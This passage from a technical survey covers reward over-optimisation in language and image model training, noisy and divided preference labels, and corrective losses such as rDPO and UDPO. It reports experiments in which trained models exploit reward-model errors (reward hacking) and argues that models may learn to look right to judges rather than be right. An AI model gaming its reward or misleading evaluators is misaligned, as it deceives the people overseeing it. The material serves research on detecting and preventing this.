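In this case, the true improvement is half the apparent one, and harder selection always increases it. Gao and colleagues observed true quality falling, so their proxies must have had errors of another kind. Rare but severe errors are enough to cause such a fall. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a glitch that the reward model scores at 10, although its true quality is −2. The model scores all other outputs correctly, and their quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The table shows what happens when a developer keeps the highest-scoring output.

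| Outputs drawn | Chance of at least one glitch | Average score of the output kept | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.62 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.22 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 7.51 | −0.07 |

This reward model ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal its error. Selecting for the highest score finds the error because the error occurs where the score is highest.

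Training can do more damage than selection because it also makes the glitch more common. The best model under the usual objective weights each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, so with β = 1 it would produce the glitch 93% of the time.

### Over-optimisation in language models

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality rises and then falls, using language models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting human votes at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of outputs instead. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then raised the proxy score, either by keeping the best of $n$ outputs or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the larger model's score as the true reward.

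The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves fitted two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. If $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, for example, the gain given by the first formula peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and falls to zero at 16. The researchers chose this formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

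Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both raised the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the number of comparisons, and treats preference data and KL divergence as separate budgets.

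The experiment shows the pattern of reward hacking more reliably than its severity. The model that stood in for human judges was always consistent and had the same architecture as the proxy models, so it probably shared some of their errors. The decline could begin earlier if people judged the outputs.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. With a weak limit on the divergence, most runs performed best within the first quarter of one pass through the data.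 Repeated examples can't have caused the decline in these runs, because it began before the models had trained on any pair twice.

The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. DPO also tends to make summaries longer, but penalising length didn't prevent the decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well.

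Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline in quality to outputs that were never compared, because the DPO loss does not determine their probabilities. They acknowledge that "reward hacking" has no clear definition without a separate proxy, so "over-optimisation" is the safer term here. Likelihood displacement again did not indicate quality, because the probability of the preferred summaries fell both before and after quality peaked.

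Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward tracked the quality of the summaries, so a developer watching those numbers would not notice the decline.

### Biases of image reward models

Hong and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Janus-Pro-1B, an image generator with about a billion parameters, using a different reward in each run. The four rewards were HPS, the human preference predictor by Wu and colleagues; the object detector Grounding DINO; a fine-tuned model that checks whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

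Training on HPS raised the HPS score and a separate predictor of beauty, but lowered both measures of agreement with the prompt. The images became vivid and oversaturated, and the metrics began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Training on either of the prompt-based rewards raised agreement with the prompt but lowered the HPS and beauty scores. These models produced simple scenes with one object in the centre.

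Every reward, including the combination, also led to structural faults such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training didn't remove them, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with such faults and one without. HPS scored the faultless image higher in 53% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from guessing. ImageReward did so in 68% of pairs and the beauty predictor in only 42%, so the beauty predictor tended to favour the faulty image.

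Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward, a vision-language model that is asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. They used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question rather than to retrain the model. ArtifactReward chose the faultless image in 80% of pairs. Hong and colleagues assembled both the examples and the test, which probably gave it an advantage over reward models built for other purposes.

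The effect on agreement with the prompt depends on who or what measures it. On the WISE benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge, HPS training improved the smaller version of Janus-Pro in every respect but made the larger one less faithful and less realistic.

| Model and reward | Agreement with prompt | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B, no further training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
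| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, no further training | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

The smaller model had more room for improvement, which may explain the difference. Adding ArtifactReward made both models' images more realistic and slightly less beautiful, as one would expect if HPS had been rewarding exaggerated colour.

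FLUX.1-dev showed similar drifts when Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it with GRPO in *Pref-GRPO*. When HPSv2 was the reward, its score kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. When the reward was UnifiedReward, a vision-language model, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

Wang and colleagues also tested how well the models followed detailed prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. HPSv2 training lowered the overall score from 61.3 to 58.8, and adherence to the requested style fell the most, from 83.9 to 75.2. Yet PickScore, ImageReward and a beauty predictor, none of which was used in training, all scored the resulting images slightly higher than the original model's. A second automatic metric is therefore weak protection against reward hacking if it shares the first one's bias. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026)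 note in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* that HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward are all fine-tuned versions of CLIP or the similar network BLIP, which limits what they can detect.

### Magnified score differences

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to GRPO, which divides scores by their standard deviation within a group. This magnifies negligible differences between similar images, an effect they call illusory advantage. This explanation fits their observation that HPSv2, whose scores differ less within a group, led to collapse sooner than UnifiedReward.

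Pref-GRPO replaces scores with win rates. A second model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If four images are clearly ranked, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

They argue that these larger differences make training more stable. But GRPO also divides the win rates by their standard deviation, which removes the larger spread. In the earlier example with scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05, the advantages ran from −1.07 to 1.60. Win rates give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, which are about as large. If the order of the four images is mostly noise, the updates are still mostly noise. Win rates do remove the incentive to push a score far beyond what it takes to win, and a model that compares two images directly may also judge them more reliably.

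One experiment separates the effect of converting scores to win rates from the effect of using a dedicated comparison model. Training on UnifiedReward scores gave 63.6 on the prompt-following test. Converting the same scores to win rates gave 64.3, and using the dedicated comparison model gave 69.5. The conversion helped with reward hacking, visibly reducing the drift towards dark images, but most of the measured improvement came from the comparison model. With eight images per group, the comparisons raised the time needed to compute rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step.

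### Arena's experiment with votes and checklists

Ban and colleagues tested whether a much larger collection of human choices would be enough. They used DiffusionNFT to train generators to raise either PickScore or the score of their own reward model, which they had fitted to about 5 million votes from Arena. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the resulting images with the original model's for 1,000 real user prompts, so a 50% win rate means no change.

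When trained on the preference reward alone, FLUX.2 won 50.7% of comparisons with the Arena reward and 46.1% with PickScore. A second generator, Ideogram 4, won 26.6% and 33.4%, even though its training also rewarded rendering text correctly. Each figure comes from the best of five saved versions. The FLUX.2 models became less faithful to the prompt as training went on, but the images from the model trained with the Arena reward remained at least as attractive as before. Ban and colleagues suggest that a single score lets gains in beauty make up for missing objects.

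They then added rewards for specific requirements. Gemini turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, 18 on average, and a vision-language model answered them for every image. Training with the checklist alone produced bare, washed-out images. When the checklist was combined with the preference reward, the generator sometimes added objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. A second checklist penalised such additions, but only for prompts that left little room for invention. With the Arena reward, applying this second checklist to every prompt lowered FLUX.2's win rate from 64.2% to 60.5%.

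The researchers examined 205 of the resulting model's failures and built detectors for garbled text and unwanted photorealism. If a detector finds a fault, it caps the image's preference reward at 0, so a reward of 1.5 becomes 0 but a reward of −0.5 stays the same. Avoiding the fault earns nothing extra. The researchers also tried replacing the cap with a bonus for passing the detectors. With the Arena reward, the win rate was 63.5% using the cap and 52.6% using the bonus. With PickScore, it was 57.1% using the cap and 41.9% using the bonus.

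The last step averaged the fine-tuned parameters of the best model trained with vetoes and the best one trained without them. The table gives FLUX.2's win rates over the original model, in percent.

| Rewards | Gemini, Arena reward | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena reward | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| Preference and first checklist | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
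| With second checklist | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| With vetoes | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points from the choice of prompts. The two judges disagree about which preference reward harmed FLUX.2 more when used alone, but both rate Ideogram 4 well below the original model after preference-only training. The evidence for the checklists is much stronger than for the vetoes, which didn't improve the overall result. On 791 prompts from another source, preference-only training with the Arena reward reached 52.7% and the averaged model reached 60.1%, so the harm from relying on preferences alone also depends on the prompts.

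When the reward model was used with both checklists, FLUX.2's win rate rose with the number of votes the model was fitted to, from 53.7% with 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full collection. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding about the amount of data. But without the checklists, even the full collection gave almost no improvement.

FLUX.2's 69-point gain in blind human votes on Arena supports the complete method, though each rating has a margin of error of 13 to 14 points. Ideogram 4 gained only about 20 points, and the new version's rating has a margin of error of 13. Voters didn't judge the preference-only models, so the evidence that they got worse comes from AI judges.

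Ban and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. All six researchers have ties to Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, though blind voting limits the scope for favouritism. They trained their reward model on votes from the same site where they tested the generators, and other users may have different tastes. One of the six, Cho-Jui Hsieh, also worked on the ArtifactReward study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

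### Loss of variety

A reward model scores one image at a time, so its score doesn't measure whether a generator draws the same thing for every request. Suppose a generator draws 100 kinds of lighthouse with equal probability. Always drawing the highest-scoring kind adds $\ln 100\approx4.6$ to the KL divergence, which at β = 0.1 reduces the objective by 0.46. If that kind scores more than 0.46 above the average, always drawing it gives a higher objective than keeping the original variety. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.46 means only about 61% of people would choose it over an average one.

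Reduced diversity isn't always a fault. Someone restoring a photograph may be glad that every attempt comes out well, and the enlargement models that Wu and colleagues trained became more consistent mainly because their worst outputs improved. The loss matters more when a user asks for four designs to choose from. Hong and colleagues found less diversity in models trained on the object detector or the prompt-checking model. They also cite DRaFT, an earlier method whose fine-tuned models lost diversity and developed visual patterns specific to the reward. Developers have to compare several outputs for the same prompt to detect this loss.

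### What the remedies achieve

The usual safeguard is a stronger KL penalty. In the example with the glitch, raising β from 1 to 5 reduces the glitch's share from 93% to less than 1%, but it also reduces the improvement in the other outputs' average quality from 1 to 0.2. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from the original, whatever the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this may depend on their settings. Ban and colleagues used a penalty weight of only 0.0001 for FLUX.2 and 0.001 for Ideogram 4, so their results don't show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the decline.

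Early stopping is simple and can preserve most of the gain if developers know when to stop. They can't rely on the number of steps, since the collapse came at around step 160 in one study and after 1,200 in another. The reward and the training loss don't show when to stop either, so developers need a separate check, ideally by people. With 400 votes on each saved version, a win rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a slight decline. Early stopping also doesn't help when the reward makes the model worse from the start. With Gemini as the judge, FLUX.2 trained on PickScore alone was worse than the original at every version tested.

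Averaging several reward models helps to the extent that their errors differ. If the errors are independent and have the same variance as true quality, averaging four models raises the share of a high score that reflects true quality from 50% to 80%. If half of the error variance is common to all four, that share is only about 62%. Experiments with combined rewards are consistent with this. Hong and colleagues found that adding the object detector to HPS made training more stable, and Wang and colleagues found that adding CLIP to HPSv2 reduced oversaturation, but neither combination removed the problem.

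Averaging the parameters of finished models is a different technique, and some evidence supports it. With PickScore as the preference reward, Ban and colleagues' average of two differently trained models won 62.6% of comparisons, while an average of two versions from the same run won 56.1%. With the Arena reward, the difference was smaller (66.0% against 64.4%). The two models being averaged failed on largely different prompts. One clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the other on 234, with only 92 in common.

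Detectors target a fault directly, and ArtifactReward made images more realistic in every combination Hong and colleagues tried on the WISE benchmark. But AI judges rated the realism, and ArtifactReward still scores the faulty image higher in about one pair in five, so harder training could exploit its errors too. Using detectors only as vetoes reduces this risk because the generator can't earn reward from them. In Ban and colleagues' experiment, vetoes improved text and faithfulness but worsened some other qualities. Vetoes also cover only faults someone has already noticed, so developers have to keep checking the images for new ones.

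## Noise and disagreement in preference data

Some of a reward model's errors come from the votes it was trained on. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from the Pick-a-Pic collection. For a prompt about the Titanic sinking into a glass of water, the recorded winner is plainly the worse picture. For a prompt about a girl who used to be a cat, 18 of the 25 people the researchers asked chose the image recorded as the loser. The first label is probably a mistake, but the second may be the honest choice of someone with a minority taste.

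### Why a vote can go against the majority

Careless judges click at random or misread the prompt. Developers can catch many of them with test questions, a method used for HPDv3, and Ban and colleagues removed careless voters before training on Arena votes. Occasional slips by careful judges get through such filters, and several training losses are designed to correct for them.

Votes on near-ties look inconsistent without being wrong. If two pictures are almost equally good, the same person may choose differently on another day, and a 51–49 split reflects a tiny difference in quality. Developers can offer a tie button or collect more votes on such pairs, but changing the 49% to match the majority would exaggerate the difference.

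Presentation can also affect judges' choices. Suppose 10% of judges always click the image on the left, and 75% of the others prefer A. A then gets 77.5% of the votes when it is on the left and 67.5% when it is on the right. If A is always on the left, collecting more votes won't remove the error. Choosing A's side at random for each judge gives it 72.5% on average, so the bias becomes random noise that pulls the result towards 50%. To account for this kind of bias, Ban and colleagues had their AI judge compare each pair in both orders.

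Real differences of taste remain even if every judge is careful and the display is neutral. No filter should remove them, and developers have to decide whose preferences the model will follow.

### How often judges agree

Studies usually measure agreement by having two people judge the same pair. If the majority share $p$ were the same for every pair, two random judges would agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The last column gives the value of $p$ that would produce the measured agreement rate.

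| What people compared | How agreement was measured | Agreement | Equivalent majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, ImageReward | Between two annotators | 65.3% | 78% |
| Images, HPD v2 | Between two annotators | 78.1% | 87% |
| Images, one Pick-a-Pic pair | Calculated from 25 people's votes | 58% | 70% |
| Music clips, MusicRL | Between annotators | 60% | 72% |
| Text summaries | Between annotators | 75% | 85% |

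For speech, the listening test of the enhancement system GSEPF gives only a lower limit on how often listeners agree. Listeners cast 63% of their votes for the new version, so two of them would agree on a recording at least 53% of the time on average. Agreement would be higher if the vote split varied between recordings.

An agreement rate of 65% could arise if everyone had the same preferences but made random mistakes 22% of the time, or if nobody made mistakes but 22% of people had the opposite taste. It therefore doesn't mean that 35% of the labels are wrong. Asking the same people again can help distinguish these cases, because people repeat answers that reflect a settled taste but usually don't repeat random mistakes.

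Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, write that usually 20% to 40% of pairs in real datasets are noisy, citing Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024). Before using such a figure to correct the labels, a developer would need to confirm that it counts only mistakes, not differences of taste.

### Random flips

The simplest model of mistakes assumes that each label flips with the same probability ε, whatever the pair. If a share $p$ of people prefer A, the recorded share is

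$$q=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

If 90% of annotators prefer one output ($p=0.9$) and 20% of labels are flipped at random ($\varepsilon=0.2$), the measured preference rate is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. The Bradley–Terry gap between the scores falls from $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ to $\ln(0.74/0.26)=1.05$. Larger gaps shrink more. A 99% majority becomes 79.4%, which cuts the gap from 4.60 to 1.35. With 20% flips, no measured gap can exceed $\ln 4\approx1.39$.

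Random flips don't reverse a majority if the flip probability ε is below 0.5 and there are enough votes. With β = 0.1, DPO's ideal model would produce A almost every time with or without these flips. The flips cause problems when data is limited. If each pair has only one vote, a fifth of the labels are wrong, and a large network can memorise them. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks against their label, and many of those pairs are mislabelled.

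Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a loss that cancels the flips on average. Write $\ell(z)=-\ln\sigma(z)$ for the DPO loss, where $z$ is the margin with the correct label. A flipped label changes the loss to $\ell(-z)$. The corrected loss combines the two as $a\,\ell(z)+b\,\ell(-z)$, and its average over random flips is

$$\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b\bigr]\,\ell(z)+\bigl[\varepsilon a+(1-\varepsilon)b\bigr]\,\ell(-z).$$

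This equals the clean loss if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving for $a$ and $b$ gives the robust DPO (rDPO) loss, where $z$ is now the margin for the label as recorded:

$$L_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

For example, at a margin of 1 the clean loss is 0.313. With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.020 for a correct label and 1.647 for a flipped one, so its average is $0.8(-0.020)+0.2(1.647)$, which equals the clean loss of 0.313.

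Because $\ell(-z)-\ell(z)=z$, the corrected loss equals $\ell(z)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}z$. Each pair therefore has a constant extra weight in the gradient, one third at 20% flips and 2 at 40%. This strengthens the effect of correct and flipped labels alike. Correct labels still outweigh flipped ones on average, but a pair's influence no longer fades towards zero as it does in DPO. If a pair has only one label and nothing else limits the model, the loss keeps falling indefinitely.

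rDPO also needs more comparisons than DPO does with clean labels. Flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies A's lead over an even split by $1-2\varepsilon$, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound implies that rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons, or 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

rDPO must also be given the flip rate, which the proof assumes is known and developers have to tune. The table shows what happens in the example if they guess wrong. Plain DPO would fit the recorded 74%. Conservative DPO (cDPO), an earlier method by Mitchell, adds the two losses with weights $1-\varepsilon$ and ε instead of subtracting one from the other. UDPO is Wang and colleagues' new loss.

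| Assumed flip rate | cDPO's estimate of A's share | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% (correct) | 64% | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 60% | Towards 100% | Towards 100% |

cDPO moves the estimate further from the true 90%, because it guards against overconfidence without undoing the flips. UDPO recovers the right share with the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{UDPO}}=-\ln\frac{e^{z}+a}{e^{z}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

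Apart from a constant, this loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded choices under the flip model. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered it and rejected it because its average differs from the clean loss, but with unlimited data its minimum is in the right place. UDPO also gives much less weight to pairs whose labels the model gives low probability. At a margin of −5, a pair's weight is 0.99 in DPO, 1.33 in rDPO and 0.02 in UDPO, with ε = 0.2 for both corrected losses.

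Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does not harm UDPO. Their proof assumes that every pair has one right answer that all careful judges would give. In the example, 10% of people genuinely prefer B, and assuming a flip rate of 30% removes them from the estimate.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested their loss, rDPO, on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference, flipped 40% of the labels and trained GPT-2 Large for 1,000 steps. DPO's average reward was 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with flipped ones. With the flipped labels, rDPO reached 0.99 and cDPO 0.83. The reward from reinforcement learning fell from 0.99 to 0.78, and correcting the reward model's loss in the same way raised it to 0.94. These conditions favour a correction, since the flips were random, the pairs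 weren't close and the researchers had set the flip rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) describes a test on dialogue data in which rDPO was also given the true flip rate.

Wang and colleagues used real preference datasets, so the labels already contained an unknown amount of noise before the researchers flipped any. GPT-5 compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. The table gives the win rates, in percent, of Llama-3.2-3B on Anthropic's dialogue data (HH) and on Reddit summaries, for three rates of added flips. Dr.DPO is another loss designed for noisy pairs.

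| Loss | HH, 0% | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | Summaries, 0% | Summaries, 20% | Summaries, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

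DPO dropped about 16 points on both datasets when 40% of the labels were flipped, and the losses designed for noise mostly dropped less. But IPO, which doesn't correct for flipped labels, beat DPO by 14 points on summaries without added noise, so part of the newer losses' advantage may come from reducing overfitting in general. IPO also improved on HH when 20% of the labels were flipped, which suggests that differences of a few points are unreliable.

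Similarly, *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that in safety training, performance fell more slowly with cDPO and rDPO as the share of flipped preference labels rose to 30%, but still fell noticeably.

Zhang and colleagues flipped labels in Pick-a-Pic and trained two versions of Stable Diffusion with Diffusion-DPO. Training on the original labels raised the smaller version's average ImageReward score from −0.15 to 0.16, but with 20% of labels flipped it reached only 0.00. The larger version, SDXL, rose from 0.51 to 0.87 on the original labels and to 0.70 with 20% flipped. Both versions therefore lost about half the gain. These scores came from a reward model, and no people judged the images.

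Random flips may be the easiest kind of label noise to correct. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares them with length-dependent flips that favor shorter responses. Dr.DPO did worse than plain DPO once length-dependent flips reached 20%. Such systematic errors resemble a real preference for brevity in the training data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the probability of a flip vary from pair to pair and estimates it from features related to how people annotate. This can work only if the features reveal which labels are doubtful.

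Developers can also change the labels. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed every label that didn't match a model's prediction (25% of HH and 20% of the summary data), then compared DPO training on the original and changed labels. Reversing the labels raised the win rate over the model before preference training from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH, but only from 59.4% to 60.2% on summaries. These gains suggest that many of the reversed labels were mistakes. Others may have been minority preferences, which the method would erase.

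### When people really disagree

Suppose response A gets 60% of the votes and response B gets 40%. Everyone may slightly prefer A and choose it six times out of ten, or 60% of people may always want A while the other 40% always want B. If each person votes once, the two populations produce the same data, and the gap between the responses' Bradley–Terry scores is $\ln 1.5\approx0.41$. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces both responses equally often, DPO's optimal model produces A 98% of the time. People with a slight preference will hardly mind, but in the divided population 40% of users will almost never get the response they want.

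When votes split 60/40, asking the same people again can show whether they each lean mildly toward one output or are firmly divided. People who each choose that output with 60% probability would give the same answer twice only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), while firmly divided people would always repeat their answer. Developers need to record who cast each vote to make this comparison.

Disagreement can also produce a cycle even when every individual is consistent. For example, suppose three equal groups rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. This gives the two-to-one cycle described earlier, in which all the Bradley–Terry scores are equal. Indifferent people would normally produce the same equal scores, even though everyone here has a strict ranking.

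Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat such cases as examples of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be the judge's identity, the instructions the judge received or a passing mood. They prove that if every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of votes an option wins against the others. The reason is that the loss is lowest when

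$$\sum_{b}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b}P(a\text{ chosen over }b)$$

for every option $a$, so its predicted wins add up to its actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, and the ranking by score must therefore match the ranking by actual wins. (The proof also covers a small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite.)

The Borda count can rank one option above another that most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people rank three options ABC and 40% rank them BCA. A gets 60% of the vote against both B and C, so its Borda count is 0.6. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its Borda count is 0.7. The fitted scores put B about 0.31 above A and predict that 58% of people will choose B over A, when only 40% do. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces all three equally often, the ideal model would produce B about 21 times as often as A.

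If the 60% who prefer A dishonestly rank C above B, B's Borda count falls to 0.4 and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that judges may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Votes also don't measure how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who could get the grant and −1 point to each of the others. Its average value is $0.2(10)-0.8(1)=1.2$, but it loses the vote by four to one. They prove that no method using only comparisons can recover average values in every case. The ranking will usually be right, however, if hidden context makes the value of every option vary in the same way. Giving more weight to strong preferences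 could let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome.

### Models for divided preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal is to predict a range of scores for each output. In one version, the scores of an output follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the predicted chance that people choose A over B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

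where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $t$. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. Their test used the HH data, in which some judges chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model didn't receive the instructions, so they were hidden context.

They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They also measured how often its scores matched people's choices of the more helpful response.

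| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on helpfulness votes | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on harmlessness votes | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| List of scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, ranked by the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using a range of scores for each answer helped only when the researchers ranked answers by the low end of their ranges. Ranking this way suits harmful requests, where one of the two groups of judges objects strongly. For pictures, it would also penalise any unusual style that some people love and others hate. The experiment tested reward models on existing answers, but didn't test chatbots trained with those models. The bell-curve version also can't represent cyclic preferences, because the option with the higher mean always gets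 more than half the predicted votes.

Separate models for individuals or groups can serve a divided population better than a single model. With one model for each side of the 60–40 split, everyone could get the output they prefer. But each model learns from fewer votes. If a person has judged only 50 pairs of some kind, an estimated share near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The *Personalize at Test Time* experiments used only people with many recorded choices, and a typical new user has none. Group models need fewer votes from each person, but the system has to know which group a user belongs to, and storing that information may intrude on their privacy.

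A model can also predict the winner of each pair without scoring either output. It can represent the cycle correctly, but a cycle has no best option, so developers need another rule for choosing. They could have the model produce A, B and C a third of the time each. No single option beats this mixture more than half the time, though a third of users will get their least favourite on any occasion. Averaging the wins instead brings back the Borda count, and Pref-GRPO does this when it turns comparisons within a group of images into win rates. IPO doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note, but it also rewards an average chance of winning. Comparing every pair also takes more computation.

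For diffusion models, Zhang and colleagues propose Adaptive-DPO, which gives less weight to labels that look like minority choices. It compares the current model with averaged earlier versions to calculate a score $u$ for each pair. The score is high when these versions predict with high confidence that the label is wrong and their predictions also vary. The pair's weight is $1/(1+k u)$, with $k=10$ for the smaller Stable Diffusion model, so a score of 0.1 halves the weight. The method also requires a wider margin on pairs that look like majority choices.

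With 30% of labels flipped, Adaptive-DPO reached an ImageReward score of 0.31, compared with −0.05 for Diffusion-DPO. On the original labels, it reached 0.43, compared with 0.16 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.20 for a version of rDPO. Adaptive-DPO doesn't need a known flip rate or extra annotators. But it reduces the influence of genuine minority preferences as well as mistakes, and even a small β favours the majority. The reward models that scored the images can't measure how this affects the minority's satisfaction, because they give one score for everyone.

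## When human approval is the wrong target

Training can go wrong even when the labels are clean, the judges agree and the reward model predicts their choices perfectly, because people can approve of the wrong outputs. People can usually see that reward hacking has made the outputs worse, but in this case they look at the outputs and still approve of them.

The argument assumes that judges see only part of what matters, that training favours whatever influences their choices, and that it is often easier for a model to learn to look right than to be right. If all three are true, outputs will look better while the qualities judges don't see stay the same or get worse.

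The second premise follows from the formula for the best model, which multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose an enlargement model turns a blurred portrait into a soft picture 50% of the time, a sharp picture of the right person 30%, and a sharp picture of somebody else 20%. Judges who haven't seen the original score the sharp pictures about 1 point above the soft one. The table shows what the best model produces with β = 0.1, depending on how the judges score the two sharp faces.

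| Judges' scores for the sharp faces | Soft picture | Right face | Wrong face |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Equal | Almost 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong face 0.2 points higher | Almost 0% | 17% | 83% |
| Right face 0.2 points higher | Almost 0% | 92% | 8% |

A lead of 0.2 points means that only 55% of people choose that face over the other. If the wrong face has smoother skin, that could be enough to make it the usual result. But the outcome in the last row can also happen. If something in the picture gives judges a slight hint of which face is right, training magnifies the hint, and the model ends up right more often than the judges. Whether incomplete judgment ruins the result therefore depends on the third premise, which concerns whether the features that sway people correlate with the hidden quality.

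### Invented detail in photographs

An invented eyelash does no harm in a holiday picture, but invented detail could lead to a wrong diagnosis from a medical scan or a false identification from a security camera frame.

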